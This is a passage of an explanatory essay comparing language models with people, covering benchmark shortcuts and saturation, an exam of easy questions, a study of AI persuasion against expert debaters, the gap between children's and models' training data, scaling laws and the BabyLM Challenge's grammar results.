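A shortcut is a clue that lets a program answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Other researchers found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 standard Winograd sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and "it" needs to be repaired. Roofs are often repaired and trees are not, so a program can choose correctly without following the story. Such clues cannot explain all of the 2019 result, because a program that solved those 37 sentences and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below 90%. Subtler clues may have contributed, since later researchers found that scores fell significantly under stricter marking and with different training.

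Saturation means that a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 text benchmarks. They took the difference between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the random error to be expected in that difference. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index:

S = e^(−R²)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top models' scores differ by 1 point and the expected error is 4 points. R is 0.25 and S is 0.94, so the ranking of these models is mostly noise. If the scores differ by 8 points instead, R is 2 and S is 0.02, and the benchmark still separates the models well. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues call high. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

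A benchmark can be saturated before models have mastered it, because the top models may all be stuck at about the same low score. It can also remain unsaturated after several models pass the human baseline, if their scores still differ clearly from one another.

### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, whereas most new benchmarks get harder as models improve. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. More than half the questions include an image.

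The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had failed it in four tries. Four people then answered each original question using only pen and paper, and the researchers dropped it unless at least three were right. They also removed questions that turned out to be ambiguous. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same reasoning.

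Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. The table shows the five best. The last column gives the share of families in which a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions four times.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
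| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

The pattern of a model's mistakes determines how far a score of 97% falls when the model has to be consistent. If it had an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it would get all 16 answers in a family (four questions, four tries each) right in 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of families. If it instead always failed the same 3% of questions and never failed the rest, it would still get 97% of the questions right on all four tries. But 3% of 544 is about 16 questions, and if each belonged to a different family, the model would get every question right in only 120 of the 136 families, or 88%.

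The five best models averaged 86%, which is much closer to the second pattern. They mostly failed particular questions repeatedly while solving close variants of them. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but all 18 made only 11 mistakes in total in 324 tries at the other three. Ullman had found similar failures using altered stories about false beliefs.

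Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, rather than errors in language. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon put the visual share at 72%; both were among the 18 models tested. The nine best models were fully consistent 83% to 97% of the time on families without images, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. In about 8% of wrong answers, though, the model did misread the question, by solving a well-known riddle or accepting a false premise when a detail had changed.

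### What choosing questions by failure does

Suppose a person and a model each get 950 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 50 questions the model missed, the person will have about 95% of them right, while the model's recorded score will be zero. The selection created this whole difference, since the two did equally well on the full set.

Humanity's First Exam has a milder form of this problem, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. But new models may share older models' blind spots. The researchers also used answers from the models they evaluated when they checked the questions and decided which variant to drop from each family. The filtering raised human scores too. A single person got 80.3% of the candidate questions right, compared with 90.8% of the original questions that survived.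 The exam can therefore reveal blind spots, but its scores do not measure how often a model fails at ordinary requests.

The five best models score higher on a single try than a single person, who scores 90.8%. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people were consistent. If a person had an independent 9.2% chance of error on every try, she would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because some would understand a question and keep answering it correctly. Without a test of people's consistency, the 86% shows that the best models are not perfectly reliable, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

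People and models also had different strengths. People did worst on mathematics and logic and best on images, while the models did the reverse. A single total score hides this difference, as would a single language age.

### Against debating champions

Comparing a model with crowdworkers is little help in judging how it compares with people who are skilled at the task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited skilled people and gave them reasons to try hard. In the first three experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among volunteers who had chatted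 with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Extra change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 points |
| Best crowdworkers from a tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 points |

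The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, scored about 13 points. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent eight more hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The human baseline doubled between the first row and the last, but the AI stayed ahead.

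The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, as in Firestone's suggestion of giving a machine human limits, it only tied with the coached debaters. So the AI was more persuasive in the form people would normally encounter, but no better than a coached champion at persuading in 50 words. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

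In a fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among the people the researchers reached again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the volunteers were paid. The persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them down. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced politicians, salespeople or someone the listener already trusts might do better, and that speaking face to face could change the result.

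### What a score allows one to say

In July 2019, a model trained specifically on GLUE's nine English tasks had a slightly higher average score than the majority vote of five crowdworkers who had 20 practice examples per task. That is an achievement, but a much narrower one than understanding language as well as people do. The persuasion study supports a stronger claim about functional competence because it measured the effect on real listeners rather than agreement with an answer key, though it covers only one use of language.

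Reports often omit the details readers need to spell out a result in this way. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that combine images and language. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had to answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. The same details would make language benchmarks easier to interpret.

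With those details, a score can support a claim about how well a given model does one kind of task compared with a specific group of people under stated conditions. To support a broader claim about language competence, tests with different weaknesses, such as minimal pairs, newly written questions and conversations with real listeners, need to give consistent results. By that standard, the best models' command of written English is very strong, and their failures on easy questions with pictures are poor evidence against it.

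## How much language does a child need, and how much does a model?

The best models learned English from far more language than any person will ever hear or read, a difference researchers call the data gap. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears up to about a million words a month, or about 100,000 where people talk much less. In his 2026 study of word learning, he estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by age three.

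OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens in 2020. According to the research group Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 used about 15 trillion each in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion in 2025. DeepSeek (2026) reports using 32 and 33 trillion for the two versions of its V4 model. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) compare 10 to 100 million words for a young child with 1 to 10 trillion for many current models.

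### Half a million to one

A child in a talkative family has heard 30 million words by her third birthday. Llama 3's developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or 500,000 for each of those words. This ratio varies greatly with the person and the model.

| Person | Words heard or read | Tokens per word, 15-trillion-token model | Tokens per word, 33-trillion-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 3 who hears little speech | 3.6 million | 4.2 million | 9.2 million |
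| Average child of 3, by Frank's 2026 estimate | 20 million | 750,000 | 1.65 million |
| Child of 3 who hears a lot | 30 million | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| Adult of 20 who reads a lot | 400 million | 37,500 | 82,500 |

The number of words a child hears is uncertain because nobody records all of them. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, combined four studies and found yearly totals from 460,000 words in one family to 25.7 million in another, a 56-fold difference. Group averages ranged from about 3.3 million in poorer urban American families to 18.2 million in a small group of better-off ones. The studies counted different things, so Dupoux had to convert hours and utterances into words, and he warns readers to treat the results with great caution. He also assumed a small child is awake for 9 hours a day, while Frank assumed 12, which alone raises a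 total by a third.

A token is also, on average, shorter than a word. *Reading Without a Reader*, a 2026 study of small language models, assumes 1.3 tokens per word, which would reduce the ratio from 500,000 to about 385,000. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates for children.

A bigger problem is that the ratio includes everything the model learned from, such as computer code, medicine, law and dozens of languages. A 3-year-old knows none of this, so the ratio does not show how much text a model needs to match her English. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a more relevant figure. Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, improved from 48% to 74% on English minimal pairs over about 300 billion tokens. That is about 230 billion words, or 2,300 times the 100 million or so that a child has heard by 13. But the figure comes from one small model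 at the end of its training, and less text might have been enough to reach the same score. The BabyLM challenge, a research competition, tests how well models learn from less by limiting their training text to 10 million or 100 million words.

*Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. This matches GPT-3's 500 billion tokens if the person hears about 5.4 million words a year. The same calculation gives about 6 million years for DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, although the newer model's English is certainly no worse, so such figures mostly show how much text a company chose to use.

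Counting words also leaves out everything else a child takes in. A toddler may hear "cup" while she is holding one and her father is pointing at it. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing a child's word count with a model's token count may therefore be misleading. Part of the gap may also come from testing. Frank noted in 2023 that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a large gap under fairer tests, because adults can do most of what researchers ask of models after hearing and reading far less language than models are trained on.

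### Do children learn faster as they go?

Frank estimated in 2026 that an average child hears about 561,000 words a month. At that rate, a child has heard about 6.7 million words by 12 months and twice that by 24 months. In the sample that Bates and colleagues described, the typical child said 6 words at 12 months and about 312 at 24 months.

A child's vocabulary could grow faster in her second year even if she learns no more from each word she hears than she did in her first. Psychologists explain this with an accumulator model, in which each word is a bucket and each time the child hears the word, a drop of the same size falls in. She learns the word when its bucket is full. All the buckets fill during the same period, so many of them can become full at about the same time.

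Frank tested whether the drops also get bigger. He used the word checklists of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had filled in the list at least three times for each child, so he could follow each child's progress. As in Tan and colleagues' formula for test questions, the chance that a child says a word depends on her ability, θ, minus the difficulty of the word, δ. Here her ability grows with age:

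θ = ξ + κ × log(t / a₀) + log(H)

- t is the child's age in months.
- a₀ is a reference age, which Frank set at 18 months.
- H is the number of hours a child is awake in a month, about 365, and is the same for everyone.
- ξ (xi) is the child's basic efficiency. A child with a higher ξ is ahead at the reference age.
- κ (kappa) is the acceleration. If κ is 1, each drop counts the same at every age. If it is above 1, later drops count for more.

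In this model, doubling a child's age multiplies her odds of saying a word by 2^κ. The odds are the chance that she says the word divided by the chance that she doesn't. They double if κ is 1 and rise about 1,550-fold if κ is 10.6.

Suppose that a child of 15 months has a 0.1% chance of saying "bicycle". If κ is 1, her chance at 30 months is only 0.2%, but if κ is 10.6, it is about 61%. Even between 18 and 20 months, a 50% chance of saying a word rises to about 75% if κ is 10.6, but only to 53% if κ is 1.

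The average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3 in all five sets of records. Versions of the model without acceleration fitted far worse. With κ fixed at 1, the model predicted that half of children would say the easiest words on the list by 5 months and the hardest by 254 months (about 21 years). Real children learn these words between about 8 months and 3 years. Frank also predicted the next checklist for each of 371 Norwegian children from their earlier ones. Given five earlier checklists, the version with acceleration predicted better than the version without it for 92% of the children.

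### The same test for language models

Frank then trained GPT-2, a small model design that OpenAI published in 2019, on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children. That is roughly how many words a child has heard by age three. At each stage he measured how well the model predicted 609 checklist words and fitted a curve to its progress on each one.

In this first test, the model went through the same transcripts up to 20 times, whereas a child keeps hearing new sentences. Frank therefore also trained 180 models, ten at each of 18 training-set sizes from 500,000 words to the full 24 million. In both tests κ was about 1, so the models showed no acceleration. To check that the difference did not come from the method, he fitted the children's records with the same kind of curve he had used for the models. The children's κ was still far higher. In two of the English samples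 it was about 8 to 10, and a correction raised it to between 10 and 13.

The study relied on parents' reports of which words their children said, so part of the acceleration may come from clearer pronunciation or greater willingness to talk. Frank compared how well different models fitted existing records, and did not change how children learn. His GPT-2 models were tiny by current standards. He measured only learning during training, but large models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

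A high κ alone does not prove that later drops are bigger, either. If every child began to say a word after hearing it exactly a thousand times, with each hearing counting the same, almost no children would say it at one age and almost all would a few weeks later. Frank's formula would fit this sudden change with a very high κ, even though the drops never grew.

Better evidence comes from how often children hear a word before they say it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank used transcripts to estimate how common each word is and found that children needed fewer hearings for words they learned later. If every hearing counted the same, and words were otherwise equally hard, a word ten times rarer would take ten times as long to learn, but children learn rarer words much faster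 than that.

The checklist somewhat weakens this evidence, because its makers chose words that many toddlers say. It is unlikely to include a rare word that a child must hear thousands of times to learn. Children probably learn more from each word they hear as they grow, but the size of κ depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

### What does ten times more data buy?

Language models improve with more data in a very regular way, which researchers describe with a scaling law:

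loss = E + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, and researchers average this over many words. D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will say next. The rest of the loss, B / D^β, is the part that more data can remove. Researchers estimate B and β (beta) from experiments.

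For the GPT-2 models and the checklist words, Frank estimated E at 2.94, B at 312 and β at 0.32. The table shows the loss calculated from these estimates, and its last column converts that loss into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct word. The third row is a projection, because the largest training set had 24 million words.

| Training data | Removable loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct word |
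|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million words | 2.83 | 5.77 | 1 in 320 |
| 24 million words | 1.36 | 4.30 | 1 in 74 |
| 240 million words | 0.65 | 3.59 | 1 in 36 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.94 | 1 in 19 |

Each tenfold increase in data removes 52% of the removable loss, whatever the starting point, because 10^−0.32 is 0.48. The first tenfold increase in the table adds under 22 million words and lowers the loss by 1.47, while the second adds 216 million words and lowers it by only 0.71. Each halving of the removable loss takes about 8.7 times as much data.

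Frank describes language models as getting a constant proportional return on training text, meaning that the same percentage increase in text brings the same proportional improvement, however much the model has already had. Children's returns increase with age on a similar measure based on the words they say. A 3-year-old seems to get more from an hour of conversation than she did at 1.

Larger models follow the same kind of law, with an extra term for the number of parameters. The best-known version, with a β of 0.285, came from experiments that DeepMind used in 2022 to design its Chinchilla model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reanalysed 240 results from those experiments and got 0.366. Ten times more data removes 48% of the removable loss with the first value and 57% with the second. Frank's β for much smaller models lies between the two.

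### Why might children need so much less?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for children's advantage, and more than one may be right. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026; online June 2025) combines several of them in a constructivist framework, in which children build up a language from what they hear and do. Judging by the paper's keywords, the framework's four components are a brain ready for language, an environment that reaches several senses, active learning, and development that changes the learner. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary, children's advantage comes more from how they learn than from how much information they receive.

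The framework is meant to guide future theories. It includes so many possible causes that no single experiment could refute it, and researchers have to test its parts separately.

Evolution may have given babies a head start in learning language. Some psychologists think that infants are born expecting the world to contain lasting objects and people with goals, which would reduce the evidence they need to work out what words refer to. But genes can hold only a limited amount of information. Dupoux points out that a program for recognising the speech sounds of a single language took up about 400 megabytes, while the part of the human genome that differs from apes' holds about 40. Babies therefore can't inherit finished systems for thousands of languages, but they could inherit a few general expectations that greatly reduce how much speech they need to hear.

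Built-in structure is a better explanation for why a child might start ahead of a model than for why her learning speeds up. In Frank's terms, a fixed advantage at birth would raise ξ and leave κ unchanged.

A child can see, hold and taste what people are talking about, while a model trained on text has to learn what a cup is from other words. Sensory experience should help most with words for visible things and least with grammatical words such as "of". But in Frank's data, children also needed to hear grammatical words fewer times as they got older, though the drop was less steep than for nouns. Sight and touch may explain much of the gap between children and models for "cup", but they are unlikely to explain all of the acceleration in children's word learning.

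**Social interaction.** Adults often use short sentences, simple words, many questions and a lot of repetition when they talk to small children, according to *The function and evolution of child-directed communication*. A parent might say, "Look at the dog. See the dog? The dog's running." Children who hear more repetition of this kind tend to understand more words.

But children in some communities learn to talk even though adults seldom speak to them. The table compares speech addressed to children with speech they can overhear, using figures from *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*. The studies used somewhat different methods, so small differences mean little.

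| Community | Speech to the child, minutes per hour | Other speech around the child, minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Shipibo-Konibo (Peru) | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Tseltal Mayan (Mexico) | 3.6 | 21.1 |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 3.1 | 35.9 |

Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, adults speak to infants for only about one minute an hour, according to a study cited in *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) reports that Tseltal infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings that nobody would have addressed to a baby and that they must have learned by overhearing.

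Being spoken to is therefore useful but not necessary for learning some words. This does not rule out social explanations, because an infant who overhears a greeting can also watch who arrives and how people react. Text gives a model much less of this social information. In 2023 Frank cited ChatGPT as possible support for the social explanation, since people's ratings of its answers had probably made it better at conversation. But that training came after the model had processed an enormous amount of text, so it doesn't show that interaction reduces the amount of text a model needs.

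Children also influence what they hear. Suppose a girl at the zoo knows the names of 15 of its 16 animals. If her father names animals at random, she will wait an average of 16 names to hear the one she lacks. If she points at the unfamiliar animal, she may hear it at once. A model in ordinary pretraining gets whatever text comes next, even if it repeats what the model has already learned. The framework of Rowland and colleagues gives exploration a large role. Exploration could also explain some of the speedup in language learning as children get older, because a child who can crawl, point and ask questions has more ways to get the input she needs than a newborn.

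**Maturation.** A child's brain also changes while she learns. Between birth and age three, her memory improves and she recognises familiar words faster, which leaves her more time to work out the unfamiliar ones in the same sentence. A language model usually ends training with the same number of parameters it started with. Maturation is a natural explanation for a rising κ, but its effect is hard to measure separately because so many things improve at once in a small child.

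What a child already knows can help her learn the next word. If she knows "goat" and "deer" and hears "Look at the ibex!" in front of three animals, she can guess that the ibex is the third. Grammar also helps, since "an ibex" must be a thing and "ibexing" would be an action. Frank considers this "learning to learn" a likely reason that vocabulary growth accelerates, along with maturation. However, he cites earlier simulations in which known words made later ones easier to learn, which changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not make it accelerate by itself. Acceleration may require something stronger, such as the child getting better at inferring what a speaker means.

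Frank's study makes two simpler explanations for children's accelerating learning less likely: that they hear more language per hour as they get older, and that parents tailor their language to them. Recordings from four other projects show that adults talk to 3-year-olds about as much per hour as to infants. Parents also don't usually adjust their language closely to what a child is ready for, and models have not learned better when given simpler text first.

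### Telling the explanations apart

Children adopted from abroad could help separate the effects of maturation from those of learning to learn. A 4-year-old who moves to a new country has a more mature brain than a baby but knows no words of the new language. If maturation is the main reason word learning speeds up, she should learn quickly from the first weeks. If children mainly rely on words they already know in the same language, she should start almost as slowly as a baby and then speed up. Neither result would be conclusive, because she also has knowledge of people and things that she gained through her first language.

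Researchers have more freedom with models than with children. They can train two identical models on the same words and give only one the matching video. They can let one model choose its next sentence while the other gets sentences at random, or enlarge one network during training as a rough imitation of a growing brain. Feng and Frank mostly keep the model the same and change the language it receives, which is the right design for questions about input. Dupoux recommends the reverse for questions about built-in structure: comparing several working models on the same realistic data to find out how little structure a learner needs at the start.

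Researchers can also test learning to learn directly. Frank cites work on training models with many small word-learning exercises so that they get better at learning new words in general. If such a model, with no visual input, no caregivers and a fixed number of parameters, then showed a κ well above 1, maturation and sensory experience would be unnecessary for acceleration, at least in a machine, though children might still depend on both.

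## What do models learn from a child's share of language?

Researchers can study children's advantage by training a model on as little language as a child gets. If a model could learn good English from 10 million words, the data gap would mostly reflect how companies choose to train their models. If it couldn't, what it failed to learn would offer clues to what models lack.

### The BabyLM Challenge

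Research teams have competed in the BabyLM Challenge since 2023. Each team trains a model on a limited number of words, and the organisers score all the models on the same tests. One track allows 10 million words, which an average child has heard by about 18 months on Frank's estimate. The other allows 100 million, which a child reaches at about age 13. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the fourth round and lists the text that the organisers supply for the larger track.

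| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| Transcribed conversations with children | 28.4 million |
| Children's stories | 25.5 million |
| Film and television subtitles | 21.8 million |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15.3 million |
| Conversations between British adults | 7.6 million |
| American telephone calls | 0.2 million |

Less than a third of this text is talk with children, and a good part of that is the children's own speech. Some written language should be included because parents read stories aloud, but Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, find no agreement among researchers on how much. Teams may also replace the supplied text with their own. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learned from equal parts of the official text, educational web pages and text generated by another language model, so only about 10% of its words came from talk with children.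 That other model had learned from far more than 100 million words, and GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from this larger training set.

A child hears most sentences once, but a model can go through the same text many times. In the first two rounds the organisers set no limit on this repetition, arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this large assumption about how children learn. According to figures that Vázquez Martínez and Yang collected, the larger GPT-BERT processed about 31 billion tokens in training, so it went through its 100 million words more than 200 times.

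After the 2024 round, the organisers concluded that teams with more computing power got better results. Since 2025 they have ranked only models that process at most ten times their word limit, which usually means ten passes over the text. Choshen and colleagues consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and want small research groups to have a chance of winning.

Several ideas borrowed from childhood have not helped models much. Giving them easy text first, sorted by sentence length, variety of words or complexity of grammar, did not produce consistent gains. Ordering the text according to the model's own progress made more difference, though nobody orders the language a child hears that way. None of the models trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and none trained by interacting with a larger "teacher" model beat the best of those trained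 in the ordinary way. This is weak evidence against the idea that sight and conversation help children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for seeing and handling real objects. In 2026 the organisers merged these tracks into the main ones and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together.

### How much grammar do small models learn?

The usual grammar test in this research is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar, and guessing would score 0.5. Twenty adults judged 335 pairs each. They scored close to 0.9 individually, and their majority vote scored 0.96. Bazin and colleagues think adults are a fair comparison, because by the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do.

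| Model | What it learns to predict | Score after 10 million words | Score after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | the next word | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MiniBERTa | hidden words | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | hidden words | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | both | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Leading entries of 2025 | both | 0.71 | 0.77 |

(The review's text gives GPT-BERT 0.81 after 10 million words, but its table of scores has 0.71, probably by mistake. The best score is about 0.8 either way, because ELC-BERT reached 0.80.)

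A program that could judge 72% of the pairs correctly and guessed the rest would score 0.86. So the best small model nearly matches an individual adult on this test. Much of the learning happens early. MiniBERTa scored 0.59 after a million words, gained 0.14 from the next nine million, and only 0.07 from the 90 million after that.

The two leading entries of 2025 were variations on GPT-BERT, yet they scored about 0.1 lower than it did. The organisers limited repetition that year, which probably explains much of the drop, although the training texts also differed. GPT-BERT's high score therefore shows what a model can learn from hundreds of passes over 100 million words, and is weaker evidence about a learner who hears them once.

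Models that fill in hidden words do better than those that predict the next word, since they can use the words on both sides of a gap. But Bazin and colleagues argue that next-word models are the better comparison with a child, who has to hear and produce words in order. Of the next-word models, GPT-2 has the best score on the BabyLM text, at 0.75.

### The dog that is barking

Much of what BLiMP tests is common in everyday speech. Linguists who study how children learn are more interested in rules for which a child hears very little evidence. The standard example is the yes-or-no question. To turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A learner could explain this with either of two rules: move the first "is" in the sentence, or move the "is" in the main clause.

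The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while moving the main clause's "is" produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" To use the correct rule, a learner has to treat "the dog that is barking" as a single unit instead of just counting words from the left.

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two small models trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. They showed the models questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. A transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) followed the correct rule 26% of the time, and a model of an older design followed it 15% of the time. Choosing at random between the rules would give about 50%, so both models had learned a bias toward the wrong rule.

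In 2026 Xiulin Yang and colleagues published PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs about rules of this kind. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words of mostly spoken, child-oriented English scored 0.65 overall, but did hardly better than guessing on forming questions. Training on 50 million words raised the overall score only to 0.69 and did not improve question formation. More text of the same sort may help eventually, but these results give little reason to expect it soon.

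Training models on talk with children, the kind of language children learn from, has had mixed results. Two copies of GPT-2, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children and the other on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, both scored 0.61 on BLiMP. On PoSH-Bench, however, GPT-2 scored higher after training on child-oriented text (0.65) than on the same amount of Wikipedia (0.49).

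Bazin and colleagues take this inconsistency as a sign that models and children learn differently, because a good model of a child should be sensitive to the kind of language children hear. This inference is not strong, since children in some communities learn to talk although adults rarely address them, so child-directed speech may matter less to children than the argument assumes. Bazin and colleagues answer that these children still learn only from speech, not from encyclopedias. But a transcript lacks the rhythm and pauses of speech and the sight of whatever people are talking about, and without these a conversation may be no more useful to a model than an article.

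### "The dog" or "a dog"?

BLiMP tests only grammar, while Vázquez Martínez and Yang's study of "a" and "the" also tests whether a model picks the word that suits the conversation. It compares 45 models with the 12 English children described earlier. Most of the models came from the BabyLM Challenge or were trained on similar amounts of text, and the children had probably heard 10 to 20 million words.

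One measure, free combination, is whether a speaker uses as many nouns with both words as Yang's formula predicts. The children pass. Some learners do fail the test, and Yang had used it in 2013 to show that Nim Chimpsky, the chimpanzee who learned signs, did not combine them freely. But a speaker could pass without knowing when each word is appropriate, by tossing a coin to choose between them.

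The other measure is the change rate, which is how often a child switches between "a" and "the" when replying with a noun the mother has just used with one of them. For example, when a mother asks John what happens in the carwash, the researchers check whether he says "a carwash" in his reply. The final column adds a model with invented probabilities.

| Mother's phrase | Child's phrase | Did the child change? | Model's probability of changing |
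|---|---|---|---|
| "the dog" | "The dog won't stand up properly" | no | 0.1 |
| "a gate" | "Found a gate" | no | 0.2 |
| "an itch" | "That's the itch over there" | yes | 0.7 |
| "the carwash" | "Train's had a carwash" | yes | 0.6 |

The child changed in two exchanges out of four, a rate of 0.5. The model's rate is the average of its probabilities, (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.4. The child made the natural choice each time. "That's an itch over there" would be grammatical, but it would suggest the child had just noticed a new itch. These exchanges were picked to show both kinds of reply. Over whole transcripts, the children's rate was close to the adults' 21.5%.

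A model passes this test if its change rate is not significantly different from the adults'. The table gives some of the results.

| Speaker or model | Words heard or used in training | Combines freely | Chose the child's word | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 10 to 20 million | yes | | 22.6% |
| LTG-BERT, small version | 10 million | yes | 64.0% | 43.3% |
| BabyLlama | 10 million | yes | 87.0% | 25.7% |
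| GPT-BERT, BabyLM baseline | 100 million | yes | 89.8% | 24.7% |
| LTG-BERT, BabyLM text | 100 million | yes | 77.4% | 31.4% |
| LTG-BERT, British National Corpus | 100 million | yes | 86.6% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion | yes | 85.3% | 23.9% |
| T5-base | 156 billion | no | 84.6% | 23.9% |

Thirty of the 45 models pass the free-combination test, though four of them pass only because they almost always choose "a". The other 26 include two trained on only one million words. So small models learn this piece of grammar easily, without any built-in knowledge of articles or nouns.

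Very few models use "a" and "the" as people do in conversation. Many of the small models switch from the word the mother just used about 43% of the time, twice as often as people. A model that always answers "a" would switch about half the time, because mothers say "the" about half the time, so these small models make little use of what the mother just said. Only two models pass both tests, and both were trained on more language than the children had heard: the LTG-BERT trained on 100 million words of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech, and RoBERTa-base, trained on 30 billion words.

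The pass mark makes the gap look wider than it is for the better small models. BabyLlama, trained on 10 million words, changed the word 25.7% of the time and failed, while RoBERTa-base changed it 23.9% of the time and passed. The measure also compares overall rates, not individual choices. In the four exchanges above, a speaker who changed the word for the dog and the gate but kept it for the itch and the carwash would match the child's rate of 0.5 and be wrong every time. Conversely, the GPT-BERT baseline chose the same word as the child more often than either of the models that passed, but it still failed.

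That high agreement may partly reflect memorization, since the official BabyLM text includes the transcripts the researchers used for the test. The two successful models were not trained on those transcripts, so their results are more convincing.

More text does not by itself explain success. RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa-base trained on at least as much text, failed with a change rate of 27.0%. The two 100-million-word LTG-BERTs in the table have the same number of parameters and trained for equally long, so the kind of text probably caused most of the difference between them. The successful one also needed a lot of repetition, processing 124 billion tokens in roughly a thousand passes over its text. Vázquez Martínez and Yang say it is unclear why some models succeed and others don't.

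All 45 models have fewer than a billion parameters, because testing even these took about 14 days of computing. The study is therefore about what models learn from limited text. It did not include frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, and its results are not evidence that those models misuse "a" and "the".

### Sixty-one hours with Sam

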